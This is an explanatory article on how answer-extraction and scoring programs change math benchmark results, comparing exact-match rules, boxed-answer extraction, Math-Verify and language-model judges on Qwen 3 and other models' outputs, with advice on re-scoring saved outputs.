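Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and models derived from Qwen took almost all the places just below them. On the overall leaderboard, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

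Taking marks from a model for ignoring the layout in five worked examples is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, but people read this score as a measure of mathematical ability. Some of the rejected answers also did use the required phrase, and the code rejected them because it couldn't handle the mathematics.

### The same outputs, 20 points apart

Newer models can still lose many marks to scoring code. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), an analysis from May 2026, began when two programs differed by about 20 points on the same MATH-500 outputs from Qwen 3. The models wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the prompt told them to finish with a line beginning "Answer:". The analysis scored these solutions with three programs:

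- A looks for the "Answer:" line and compares the text after it with the reference, character by character, after some normalising.
- B does the same but also looks for a boxed answer if it finds no such line.
- C is Math-Verify, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

| Model and test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, MATH-500 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B, MATH-500 | 35.1 | 71.7 | 94.5 |
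| Qwen 3 8B, AIME 2024 | 5.0 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B, AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 76.7 | 80.0 |

For the 8B model on MATH-500, extracting boxed answers added 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2. The second gain corresponds to the original disagreement of about 20 points, and the analysis attributes it to recognizing symbolically equivalent answers. For example, program B rejected 2√2 when the reference was √8, and x² − 2x + 1 when the reference was (x − 1)².

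Math-Verify also extracts answers slightly differently, so some of the 18.2 points could come from extraction errors. The AIME results suggest that this share is small. AIME answers are whole numbers, which have few equivalent forms, and Math-Verify added only 2.5 to 3.3 points there. The choice of program also changes which model scores higher. On MATH-500, the 14B model leads by 16.5 points with A but trails by 6.4 with B and 1.8 with C.

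### Why the errors follow families and years

Models learn how to present answers from their training data. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four Qwen 3 models scored almost the same on MATH-500 whether the prompt asked for a boxed answer or didn't specify a format, which suggests that they box their answers by default. A program that looks for the phrase from Minerva's evaluation works for models that copy the format of the worked examples, as base models often do, but it misreads a later model that has learned to use boxes, and code written for boxes can misread an older model.

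When the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line instead of a boxed answer, Qwen 3 4B's score fell from 81.0% to 39.1%. Part of the drop came from scoring code that missed correct answers, which better code can fix. Across all three tests in the study, 18.1% of the 4B model's solutions had the right answer in a box that the code ignored, compared with 2.7% for the 32B model. Even with those solutions counted as correct, both models scored well below their results with the boxed prompt, so Sang and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models solve fewer problems. Better scoring code can't fix that part of the drop.

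Further training can change a model's answer format again. The Qwen 3 analysis also tested the 8B model after training that made its solutions shorter. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under program A but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-Verify. The trained model often wrote a plain "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify couldn't read some of those answers, such as a person's name. A second pass that handled these lines recovered 3.2 points for the trained model and at most 0.7 for the original, so most of the apparent decline was a scoring error.

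The same problem affects comparisons between developers' models. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied several answer-extraction rules to models that reason at length. On GSM8K, Qwen 3 32B scored 33.3% with the Harness's looser rule, while an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 85.1%. With a rule that recognises more ways of stating an answer, the ranking reversed, with Qwen scoring 89.6% and the DeepSeek model 83.4%.

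Using a language model as a judge avoids the need for a fixed phrase, and it made rankings more stable in experiments by Hua and colleagues. It is especially useful outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), code based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct across many subjects. But judges also make mistakes, and the wrong judge can be worse than a simple rule. When Jo and colleagues used Qwen 3 32B to grade five models' answers to trivia questions, all five scored below 4%. With a DeepSeek model based on Llama as the judge, the same five scored 87% to 94%. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) also found systematic errors when language models only had to extract the answer.

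### Re-scoring stored outputs

If the full outputs were saved, an evaluator can check for these errors without running the models again. The evaluator can score the same outputs with several programs and read the disagreements separately for each family. The share of disagreements also limits how much the choice of program can matter. If two programs disagree on 2% of each family's outputs, switching between them can change the gap between the families' scores by at most 4 points. If they disagree on 2% of one family's outputs and 30% of the other's, the gap means little until someone has read a sample of the 30%.

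The programs need to differ in how they find answers as well as how they compare them. Using the same library twice can still help if the settings differ. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and checked whether four scoring programs still accepted them. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, even though each program was tested only on kinds of rewriting within its stated scope. The two lowest results came from two configurations of Math-Verify, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Most of these two configurations' rejections involved trivial changes, such as an added full stop or line break. Real models don't make all these changes equally often, so the figures don't show how many points any model would lose. An evaluator should report the program's name, version and settings.

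Reading only the rejected answers would miss wrong answers that were marked correct. One program Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it marks 10,001 as correct when the answer is 10,000. Two programs can also agree and both be wrong, so the sample should include some outputs on which they agree.

Rescoring saved outputs can't recover text that the model never generated. When Hugging Face found the faults in DROP, it cut the saved outputs at the first line break and scored them again. The new scores matched the models' results on other tests much better, but the missing digits of decimal answers couldn't be recovered because generation had stopped at the full stop. Fixing everything would have meant re-running more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face stopped using the test. Saving longer outputs and applying any stopping rule afterwards avoids this problem.

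Another option is to have the model extract its own answer. Jo and colleagues gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by the word "Answer:", and scored the short reply. On MMLU, Qwen 3 32B rose from 82.1% with its best extraction rule to 87.1%, overtaking the 14B version, which rose from 83.8% to 85.0%. The extra step may change some answers as well as clarify them, because it gives the model another chance to decide. An evaluator comparing an old and a new family would have to apply the step to both and check by hand that the short replies match the models' original conclusions.
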